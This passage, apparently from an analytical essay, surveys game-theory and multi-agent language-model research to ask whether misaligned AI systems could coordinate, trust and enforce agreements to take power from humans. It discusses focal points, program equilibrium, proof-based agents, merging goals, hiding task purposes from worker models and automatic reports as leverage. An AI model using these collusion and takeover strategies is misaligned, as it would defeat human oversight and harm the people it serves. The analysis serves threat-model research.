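Researchers disagree about whether extra reasoning helps models on theory-of-mind tests. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally do no better than models that answer directly. Some of the trouble came from the tests' multiple-choice format. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 tended to match their reasoning to the options, and did far better when the researchers removed them. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion, as its title states.

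### Settling on one plan

Willing partners can still fail if they choose different plans. Ideally, the plan would be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (2026) illustrates this with the story of the emperor's new clothes. Everybody could see that the emperor was naked, but this became common knowledge only when a child said so out loud.

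Two AI systems could likewise both be willing to rebel, and even suspect each other of being willing, without either daring to act. A public announcement would solve their problem but also warn people. *Who Knows Who Knows?* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that little research addresses how a group of language-model agents could reach common knowledge. Most studies test whether one agent can infer another's beliefs.

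Partners who can't talk safely might rely on a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea. Two people who each pick a number from 1 to 100 at random will match 1% of the time, but people offered a prize for matching do much better because they tend to pick numbers like 1, 50 or 100.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) gave more than 20 models the same kind of problem, using questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. It measured the chance that two randomly chosen players would give the same answer. Models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to choose the middle option while people relied on more varied cues. Telling the models to choose the answer most culturally relevant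 to humans closed the gap.

More reasoning did not help here either. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate rationale and then used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first item in the list. Since the researchers shuffled the lists, that rule did not help it match anyone else's choice.

Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups. Aharon and colleagues also prove that if players find different options salient, a unique focal point may not exist. The differences in training that could give a coalition of specialists a range of abilities also make its members less likely to find the same plan obvious.

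Focal points also depend on what each player knows about the other. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a word game. Each player has a profession and sees the same four words, and both must choose the same word without talking. The instructions always tell both players who knows the other's profession. Suppose, for illustration, that one is a baker, the other is a sailor and the words are *bread*, *anchor*, *salt* and *time*. If each knows the other's profession, *salt* is the natural choice because it suits both. If only the baker knows the other's profession, both should choose *anchor*. If neither knows, they should ignore their own professions and choose *time*.

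The study covered 14 models and 1,260 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly almost every time when one or both professions were known. Most of the other models, which were smaller, found the right word in only 20% to 30% of games when one player knew more than the other. When neither profession was known, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the instructions told it to think about its partner's knowledge. Models often treated something they knew privately as if both players knew it. An AI system that made this mistake while conspiring with another might act on a plan its partner didn't know about.

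AI agents that can communicate may still fail to agree. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could settle on a number that one of them had started with. The agents could exchange messages for up to 50 rounds, and none had any reason to prefer one number to another. Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement, and the rate fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16.

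The models were small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. The version with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for the one with 8 billion. The larger model's success rate fell from 75.4% to 59.1% when the instructions mentioned that saboteurs might be present, even though there were none. Members of a real conspiracy would have good reason to suspect saboteurs.

Better procedures can make up for some of this. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) adds a standard algorithm that filters the proposals agents receive, which restores agreement when every agent can communicate with every other. A coalition whose members can write software could use such an algorithm, but its members would first have to agree to adopt it.

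### Partners who might defect

Much of the evidence on how models treat unreliable partners comes from the prisoner's dilemma. In a typical version, two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

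Repeating a game gives players a reason to cooperate, because a partner can punish defection in the next round. Purely self-interested players who know which round is the last will defect in it, because no punishment can follow. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. People, however, usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time even in the final round.

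Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. The models could see the full history and knew how many rounds there would be. Three models show how widely they differed in the cooperation games:

| Model | Overall cooperation | Cooperation in last round | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
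|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | below 3% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A takeover resembles a last round, because the winners might never need their partners again. Gemini 3 Pro would be a treacherous ally, since it cooperated in most games up to the ninth round and then always defected. A partner would have to anticipate this, because Gemini's earlier behaviour would give little warning. The figures for the strongest models are rough, because each model played each game only once against each opponent, and the opponents followed fixed strategies.

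Some newer models seem to anticipate defection. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 in games with different partners. Average cooperation was 61.9 when the partner had a good reputation and 41.5 when it had a bad one. As the games went on, the partner's actual behaviour mattered much more than its reputation. Cooperation averaged 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones. These models have at least a simple form of the last two abilities on the list, predicting defection and acting on the prediction.

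Remembering more about a partner doesn't always make an AI system more cooperative. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B with explicit reasoning switched off. In one game, the model cooperated in every round unless the history it was given was very short. In another, it never cooperated when given the shortest history, cooperated 86% of the time with a slightly longer one, and cooperated only 9% of the time with the longest.

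### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Several studies suggest it does. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models with and without reasoning in one-off games. One was a public goods game for four players, in which all contributions are doubled and shared equally. Each point contributed returns only half a point to the giver, so the selfish choice is to contribute nothing. The table shows how often models cooperated in 100 trials, first without reasoning and then with it.

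| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Selfish reasoning also hurt the groups. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 players. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o began by cooperating 95% of the time, but o1's free-riding reduced GPT-4o's cooperation until the group as a whole cooperated less than half the time.

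*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added a way to enforce cooperation. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents decided how much of a 20-token allowance to contribute, and they could join a group whose members paid to reward or punish one another. Llama 3.3 70B, which does not use extended reasoning, contributed 18.7 tokens on average. The reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4 and was a free-rider, contributing 5 tokens or fewer, 69% of the time. However, o3-mini contributed more when its reasoning effort was raised, averaging 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high.

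Results from later models weaken the general claim further. In Affonso's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39% of the time without extended thinking and 40% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% and 26.5% of the time. The company that made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than whether it used reasoning. The models that cooperated at high rates with generous partners in the 2026 reputation study were also reasoning models. Training seems to determine the goals a model reasons towards, so more reasoning doesn't necessarily make it selfish.

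These games are also a poor match for a coalition in which every member is essential. A player in a public goods game can contribute nothing and still take a share, whereas self-interest in a stag hunt favours joining if the other players are likely enough to join. Affonso found much less variation in coordination games, which included stag hunts, with all 25 models scoring between 0.62 and 0.85. A model that free-rides in the laboratory might therefore join a plot that can't succeed without it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* reports the opposite, that language models "cooperate readily but coordinate poorly", and adds that neither larger models nor more reasoning reliably help. Studies of coordination range from choices between two options to household tasks with private information, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

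Selfishness can't explain every failure to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested groups of ten copies of the same model. Each copy held some of 100 pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to complete tasks. The copies lost nothing by sending information, and all were instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of the best possible result and o3-mini 50%, but the more capable o3 reached only 17%.

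To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues had a program take over half of each exchange. o3 reached 95% of the maximum when the program answered every request for information, but only 15% when the program made the requests and o3 just had to answer them. This suggests that o3 could do the work but did not help the others. The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret, because it answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game but reached only 17% of the maximum when the program made the requests. It may have struggled with the number of requests rather than with sharing itself. A small bonus for sending information greatly improved the results of models that tended to withhold it, so a coalition might fix this failure easily once it noticed the cause.

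### Training against a fixed world

These weaknesses may come from how developers train AI. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that standard training treats the world as fixed. A model learns from a fixed set of text, then from a reward system that doesn't respond strategically, and developers evaluate it with tests that don't change in response to its behaviour. It encounters other agents only as patterns to predict. Once people use the model, other agents adapt to it, and the patterns it learned no longer hold.

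Trivedi and colleagues give the example of a Friday evening in San Francisco. Competing AI systems make fake restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Many people can't get a table at restaurants that are fully booked but partly empty. Each system does its own job well, but the overall result is terrible. Trivedi and colleagues think more capable systems could make such problems worse, because the more a system exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change that pattern.

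Trivedi and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that even a superintelligent system could predict how others will adapt. A powerful new system creates situations that no past data describes. Other agents change their behaviour when they know that someone is predicting it, and the number of ways many agents might respond to one another quickly becomes unmanageable. They add that even perfect prediction would not give a system the right to impose its solution on people who had no say.

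Conspirators would not care about that last point, but they would face the same problems of prediction. No system has data on how its partners behave during a takeover, and a partner that knows others are judging its loyalty can fake it. Trivedi and colleagues expect standard methods to keep working in narrow domains, so a specialist could be excellent at hacking and still misjudge its allies.

The paper's conclusion does not rule out a coalition, though. It uses "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on arrangements that are good for it and avoids harmful ones. AI systems could fail at this and still collude. The paper cites pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices above the competitive level without explicitly communicating.

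### Cooperation without the reasoning

Those pricing algorithms suggest that training can give a system a disposition to cooperate even if it lacks these abilities and never thinks about its partners. An algorithm that tries many prices and keeps the profitable ones can end up colluding without any concept of a competitor.

Such learning normally needs many rounds of feedback, but AI systems could not safely rehearse a takeover. Trivedi and colleagues similarly argue that competition alone can't be relied on to produce cooperative AI. Selection favours cooperation when identifiable partners meet repeatedly and can punish one another, but they argue that these conditions often don't hold when companies deploy AI.

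A general disposition to cooperate could carry over from ordinary work to a takeover. Claude Opus 4.6 kept cooperating in most final rounds and may have such a disposition, although Affonso could not rule out that it doesn't apply the logic of the last round. But a system disposed to help any partner might also help the people trying to stop the plan. Experiments that vary whether the partner is human test part of this. Dispositions can also change between versions, so a coalition that relied on them could lose a member in a routine update. In Affonso's data, cooperation among small OpenAI models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

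Alternatively, one general system could do the reasoning while specialists do the work. Developers already build coordinators like this. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) describes a model trained to divide tasks among other models. It learned which ones were better at planning or writing, and its results across mathematics, general knowledge and programming beat those of every model it directed. It sometimes succeeded by giving the final check to a smaller model after stronger ones had failed. The coordinator in *ToolOrchestra* (2025) has only 8 billion parameters, but its tools include GPT-5, web search and models specialised in mathematics and code.

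A coordinator could supply much of what the specialists lack. It could choose the plan, so that they would not need a focal point, and announce it to all of them at once, which would help make it common knowledge. Tomašev and colleagues note that a digital coordinator could in principle deal with every agent directly, without the layers of management that human organisations need.

A general AI and the specialised systems it uses form a coalition only if those systems can refuse to take part. A protein-folding program can't refuse, so a general AI that uses one is a single AI with a tool. The joining threshold doesn't apply to the program, because it takes no risk and makes no choice. The general AI does need access to its tools, and their owners can take that access away.

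GPT-5 is a general model, so even when a smaller model calls it as a tool, it could recognise a harmful request and decline it, or report it if it had the means. If it understands the plan and agrees to help, it is a member of a coalition with a leader. To get that agreement, the leader has to convince it that joining is worth the risk.

A coordinating system might hide the purpose of each task so that the models doing the work would not need to reason about partners or trust them. One model could look for a flaw in a program and another could write a persuasive email, with both tasks appearing ordinary. Since neither model would knowingly be cooperating, this would be a takeover by one deceptive system.

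## How AI systems could trust and enforce an agreement

If a plan needs every member, a member that expects the others to join gains nothing by staying out, but it may still gain by betraying them. It could report the plan to its developers in exchange for better treatment, or wait until humans have lost power and then seize its partners' shares. Two systems that can betray each other in this way face a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs given earlier, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. In the one-shot version, they play once and never meet again.

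A promise to cooperate doesn't change these numbers, so each system still does better by defecting, whatever its partner does. A system that intends to defect has as much reason to make the promise as one that intends to keep it, so the promise doesn't show what the system will do. This is a commitment problem, because each side would gain by breaking the deal and cannot bind itself to keep it. People often solve such problems with contracts that courts enforce, but no court would enforce an agreement to take power from humans.

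Recent language models behave much as this reasoning predicts. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four one-shot dilemmas. The newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the dilemmas.

### Programs that read each other

Because AI systems are programs, they could secure an agreement in a way that people can't. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which two players each submit a program to a shared computer, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. Both players could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

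Both players then get 3. A player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither can do better by changing its program alone, so the two programs form what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The players cooperate in a one-shot game without having to trust each other's character.

However, the programs have to match exactly. In a podcast interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld points out that the agreement would break if one program contained an extra space, or if it were reworded as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate" without changing its meaning. Specialists from different companies could not meet this requirement. Copies of one model could, but they all have the same abilities.

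Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including very unequal ones, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others set out to punish it. In Oesterheld's example, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs here, the first gets 1.8 on average and the second 3.8. The first player accepts this because any other program would leave it with at most 1. So programs that read each other's code can enforce a bargain, but the players still have to agree on how to divide the gains.

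### Agents that look for proofs

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes agents that reason about each other's behaviour instead of comparing the texts of their programs. One of them, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no partner can exploit it.

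It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks like an endless circle. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with the rule. A result in logic called Löb's theorem settles the matter. It concerns formal systems that include basic arithmetic, and holds for any statement P:

*If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P.*

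By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for a particular P only if it can also prove P itself. This is surprising because the statement sounds trivial. The theorem implies that a consistent system can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does. The argument then runs as follows:

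1. The first FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so if B is provable, A is true. Likewise, if A is provable, B is true. The proof system can establish both facts from the agents' code.
2. Suppose "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable and so is B.
3. By step 1, A and B are then both true. The system has therefore proved that if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "A and B".
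5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates.

The two agents can have different code, and even use different proof systems if these have enough in common. However, the outcome depends on what they try to prove. If each agent defects when it can prove that its partner defects, and cooperates otherwise, then by the same argument both will defect. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Oesterheld, compares the proof to a self-fulfilling prophecy.

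A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the approach to agents with limited computing power. Such an agent might check only proofs of up to a million characters, but two of them can still cooperate if their limits are high enough.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would score 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, and their improved agent, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against programs that always cooperate. A coalition of AI systems that reasoned this way would cooperate among themselves and exploit any AI system that cooperated unconditionally.

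### Agents that simulate their partners

A simpler approach is for each program to run its partner's program and copy what it does. But if both programs do this, each keeps running the other and neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, the program runs its partner's program with itself as the opponent and copies the result.

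When two such programs play each other, each simulation may start another, but every level has a probability ε of cooperating without running a further simulation, which ends the chain. Each level above then copies that cooperation. If ε is 0.1, the chain has ten levels on average. The program resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move.

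Because the program cooperates outright with probability ε, a defector can sometimes exploit it. With ε at 0.1, a partner that always defects gets an average of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, far less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. With these payoffs, a partner can gain by defecting some of the time only if ε is above 1/3.

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that the simulating program and FairBot also cooperate with each other, as do some other agents of both kinds. Systems that adopted different methods might therefore not need to agree on one in advance. However, the program that cooperates only with exact copies defects against all the others.

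The simulating program runs into difficulty when a coalition has more than two members. With three players, each simulation starts almost two more on average, so their number can grow without limit. Simulating one partner chosen at random avoids this growth but may reveal too little, because a simulated partner that defects might be a traitor or might be punishing the third player for defecting. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs access to the same sequence of random numbers, so that their simulations stop together. This restores nearly the full range of outcomes that Tennenholtz found. Without the shared sequence, no program that works by simulation can achieve all of them.

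### Language models reading strategies

Early contests between programs that could read each other's code went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three programs in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Oesterheld recalls another early contest in which many programs looked for particular words in the opponent's code as a sign of cooperation. He remembers that the winner included those words and defected anyway.

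Language models read code much better than those programs did. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative strategy names, and 84% when they replaced every name with a random string. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

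Mutual inspection could be useful even when it is far less certain than a mathematical proof. Suppose two systems each cooperate if they judge the other to be a conditional cooperator like themselves, and each judgement is independently correct with probability *a*. Each then scores 1 + 3*a* − *a*² on average. A system that always defects fools such a partner with probability 1 − *a* and scores 5 − 4*a* on average. Conditional cooperation scores higher once *a* exceeds about 0.63. At 85% accuracy, a conditional cooperator averages 2.8 and a defector averages 1.6.

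But a model that reads ordinary programs accurately may still misread one written to deceive it. In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other over ten rounds of revision. They told cooperative agents to maximise their payoff without deception, deceptive agents to deceive where it helped, and a third group simply to maximise their payoff. The deceptive agents tried most often to exploit their opponents, and only they regularly used feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead, but they gained little by it. When the researchers simulated a population in which successful types spread, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a more complex game about collecting coins, the third group took over.

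The agents' programs also examined the opponent's code less after the first round. In later rounds, the agents mostly wrote programs that responded to what the opponent had done before.

Glass used strategies written in ordinary English instead of code. In each round, one player read the other's strategy, then either split a sum equally or kept it all. Claude Opus 4.6 acted as referee, applying each strategy to each opponent. The strategy of splitting only with players who would split in return scored highest, at 59.1. Always splitting scored 48.1, and always keeping the whole sum scored 40.4. Two other models refereed the same contest and made the same decisions as Claude at least 96% of the time.

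When two such conditional strategies meet, their texts are consistent with both players sharing and with both taking, just as with two FairBots. The referee chose sharing, and Glass attributes that result to the referee, not the strategies. The referee also carried out every decision, so no player could publish a generous strategy and then take the money. Tennenholtz's shared computer prevents this in the same way. Conspiring AI systems would have no such machine, so they would need some other assurance that the code or strategy they read is the one the other system will follow.

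### The problem of mutual opacity

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that their experiments assume perfect transparency. AI systems with different owners are nearly opaque to each other. Companies guard the weights of their best models, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. An agent usually has no access to its own weights, let alone a competitor's. It can tell a partner what it intends to do, but this is only another promise. Agents can sign their messages, but a signature shows at most who sent a message, not what the sender will do.

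Having the weights would not be enough for a FairBot either. A large model consists of billions of numbers that no one can read as a list of rules. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about such a program's output, and Oesterheld raises the same doubt about the approach, which he otherwise admires. Filan suggests treating the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs about a partner. This makes the FairBot model more realistic, but he adds that Löb's theorem may have no equivalent for such beliefs.

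One AI system could simulate another without understanding how its network works. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead uses language models as approximate interpreters of one another's strategies. Both methods require access to the other system. A system that gave a partner its weights would also let that partner copy it, search it for weaknesses or train a replacement. The weights alone would also not be enough to predict an agent's behaviour, which depends on its instructions, memory and tools as well.

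Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a partial exception. Two agents built on such models could each run the other's model. But neither could be sure that the other agent was using the published version, or that its owner wouldn't retrain it later. Agents at the same company might have better access to each other, especially if they do the company's research or run its servers.

Progress in inspecting AI doesn't necessarily favour conspirators. Sceptics of AI collusion also argue that a tool that revealed whether an AI system would keep its word to another AI would help people learn whether it would keep its word to them. The system's owners have its weights, can run any test they like and have good reason to look. A rival company's system is therefore unlikely to be able to verify a model's loyalty to a conspiracy while the model's own developers notice nothing. This could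 still happen if AI systems became much better than people at using such tools, or if developers didn't use them.

Transparency also comes in degrees. Oesterheld mentions governments, which can't observe each other's thinking directly but can read each other's laws and constitutions and learn a good deal about the officials who apply them. AI systems might likewise learn enough from published descriptions and long observation to pass the 63% mark in a game with modest stakes. They would need to judge each other more accurately if betrayal brought a larger gain or did more harm to the system betrayed.

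### Copies that choose alike

A system might predict its partner without inspecting it, simply because the two are alike. Suppose that whatever one system chooses, its partner makes the same choice with probability *r*. If the first system cooperates, it expects 3*r*. If it defects, it expects 1 × *r* + 5 × (1 − *r*), or 5 − 4*r*. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff when

3*r* > 5 − 4*r*, which means *r* > 5/7, or about 71%.

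With *r* at 0.95, cooperating brings an expected 2.85 and defecting 1.2.

Barasz and colleagues trace this idea to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. Two equally rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. Since both do better if they cooperate, each should cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality".

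Causal decision theorists reject the inference because they think a choice should be judged by what it causes, and neither player's choice causes the other's. On this view, a player does better by defecting whatever the partner decides, gaining 2 if the partner cooperates and 1 if it defects. Cooperating would be evidence that the partner will cooperate too, but it wouldn't make the partner do so.

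Defenders reply that, unlike a barometer and a storm, two copies of a program run the same computation, so its output is the same in both places. Under functional decision theory, which builds on this idea, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would be best, given everything that depends on that output. Causal decision theorists answer that each copy still controls only its own move. They can accept program equilibrium, where one program responds to the text of the other, because the choice of program does affect the partner's move.

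Whether AI systems will cooperate depends more on which decision theory they follow than on which one is right. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers told language models how similar they were to their partner in a game. The models used superrational arguments more often when the partner was more similar, in up to 96% of cases. They cooperated largely because they thought it was best for themselves, and rarely out of concern for the common good. But some, including GPT models, tended to treat the partner as a separate decision-maker, as causal decision theory recommends, and then usually assumed that it would defect.

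The argument works only if the first system's decision is evidence about its partner's, as it is when both reason in the same way from the same situation. A high cooperation rate doesn't establish this. If the partner cooperates 90% of the time whatever the first system does, the first system gets an expected payoff of 2.7 from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting.

This is plausible for copies with similar instructions, but much less plausible for a hacking specialist and a persuasion specialist with different training and different things to lose. Even copies of the same model, o3, withheld information from one another in experiments by Yadav and colleagues, although sharing it had no downside for them.

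### Merging goals

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and decision theory, argues that AI systems could coordinate far more easily than people because they could merge. Human organisations spend heavily on supervising people whose aims differ from the organisation's. Unlike two people, two AI systems might combine their goals into a single agent, so that neither could betray the other.

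Suppose each system has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how much the system values it. The merged agent could maximise a weighted sum, with weight *w* on the first system's utility and 1 − *w* on the second's. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth 3 to the merged agent and mutual defection is worth 1. If only the first system defects, the outcome is worth 5*w*, and if only the second defects, it is worth 5(1 − *w*). The merged agent therefore chooses mutual cooperation if *w* is between 0.4 and 0.6. If *w* were 0.7, it would have only the first system defect, which would leave the second with 0, so the second system would do better to refuse the merger.

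The systems would therefore still have to bargain over how much weight to give each utility function. Utility functions also have no common unit, so a system could gain influence by exaggerating how much it cared. And current language models don't contain an explicit utility function that anyone could read and add to another.

The members could instead build a successor that pursues agreed goals and hand their resources over to it. They would have to work out how to give an AI system exactly the goals they intend, which their own developers failed to do. In a coalition of specialists, the expert in AI research would build the successor, and the specialists in hacking and persuasion might also be unable to tell whether it was secretly loyal to its builder.

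The handover is another chance for betrayal, because if one system transfers its resources first, the other can keep its own. They could take turns transferring small amounts so that neither risks much at any point, but the system due to make the last transfer would still have a reason to withhold it. A successful merger could produce a single AI system with all the members' abilities, in which case the coalition would be a step towards the more familiar scenario of takeover by a single system.

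### Repeated dealings and reputation

Systems that can't inspect each other or merge can still punish each other if they expect to meet again. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ, and that any defection leads to mutual defection from then on. Cooperating throughout brings an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting immediately brings 5, then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if δ is 1/2 or more.

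Game theorists call the general version of this result the folk theorem. As *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) summarises it, patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. They only need to observe each other's behaviour, without access to each other's code.

Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition with other arrangements in their four dilemmas. In some games, partners changed every round, but players could see a record of their current partner's past moves. A fuller record also covered that partner's earlier partners. In other games, players could let a mediator move for them according to a published plan, or sign contracts that made payments depend on what each player did. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. A score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 is the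 payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common.

| Arrangement | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner, repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, simple record | 0.32 | not measured |
| Changing partners, fuller record | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
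| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all these arrangements can support full cooperation. The guarantee is weaker for the simple record, which doesn't ensure that players would want to carry out the punishments they threaten. In practice, contracts and mediators worked best, but both need something outside the players to enforce the contract or carry out the mediator's published plan. AI agents doing ordinary business could use courts, banks or payment software for this. Software could also release a deposit of digital money if one conspirator betrayed another, but only if it could detect the betrayal, and no deposit would be worth more than control of the world.

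Reputation did surprisingly little to increase cooperation. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. AI systems conspiring against humans also couldn't openly advertise their record of keeping secret agreements. They could point to honest business dealings, but that would be weak evidence of how a system behaves when it could win everything by cheating once.

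Repetition worked well and needed no outsider, so it is the most promising of these arrangements for a coalition. Two systems that work together for months could build up cooperation through small favours before attempting anything dangerous. But the folk theorem applies only if the betrayed partner can still punish the betrayer in later rounds. A takeover may be the last round, so the discount factor δ could be close to 0 just when a system has the most to gain from betrayal.

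### Keeping leverage over one another

Members could try to preserve their future cooperation by each keeping something the others need or a way to harm them. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose a betrayed system can reduce the traitor's payoff by more than 2. Betraying a cooperative partner then yields less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. This requires each member to be able to retaliate, but not to read the others' code or share their goals.

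Before a takeover, each member can deter its partners from betraying it by threatening to report the plan to humans. It could also set up a message that goes to its developers automatically unless the member keeps cancelling it, so that disabling the member would not prevent the report. This threat protects members from one another only while humans can still act on a report. After a successful takeover, the members would need another form of leverage.

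Specialisation could give AI systems a reason to keep an agreement by making them depend on one another. If only one member can keep the networks secure and only one other can run the computer chip factories, neither can safely destroy the other. Specialists' differences make them hard to replace, although they also make it hard for specialists to predict one another. A coalition of specialists may therefore have a stronger reason to keep an agreement than a group of identical general systems, any of which could do the others' jobs.

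A deal that ignores leverage is unlikely to last, however fair it seems. In an example from the debate over Wei Dai's argument, two sides are considering a war that would harm both and that the stronger would win nine times out of ten. They would do better to draw lots with the same odds. But if the stronger side lost the draw, it could still go to war. The weaker side would then have to win both the draw and the war, which would cut its chance of prevailing from 10% to 1%. It has no reason to accept the lottery unless something would stop the stronger side from fighting after losing.

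AI systems may also lose leverage over each other quickly. A human expert takes decades to train, but an AI system can copy its software in minutes and may be able to train a replacement for a partner in months. The member that excels at AI research has the most to gain, because it could build its own hacker and strategist, while the others could not build a researcher. To keep the balance, the others would have to limit what it built and check that it complied by inspecting work they may not understand.

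## Whether AI systems with different goals have reason to ally

Two misaligned systems could both want to escape human control and still want different things afterwards. If both want the same computers, factories and energy for different purposes, they are rivals, and people might be able to exploit that rivalry.

### Playing the systems off against each other

The essay *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* describes and rejects the argument that people could use misaligned AI systems to keep one another in check. According to that argument, systems that are misaligned with humanity are probably misaligned with each other too. People could therefore have them supervise one another, and create situations in which each gains more by exposing another AI than by conspiring with it. Even systems that chose sides at random would side with people about half the time, and people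 could improve those odds because they decide where and how each system runs.

Eric Drexler, who proposed the Comprehensive AI Services model, lists conditions that help or hinder collusion between AI systems. He argues that developers can choose the conditions that hinder it, and his argument doesn't depend on the systems being hostile to each other.

| Condition | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion |
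|---|---|---|
| Systems that must take part | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | The plan survives | The plan fails |
| Histories and goals | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Free | A few narrow channels |
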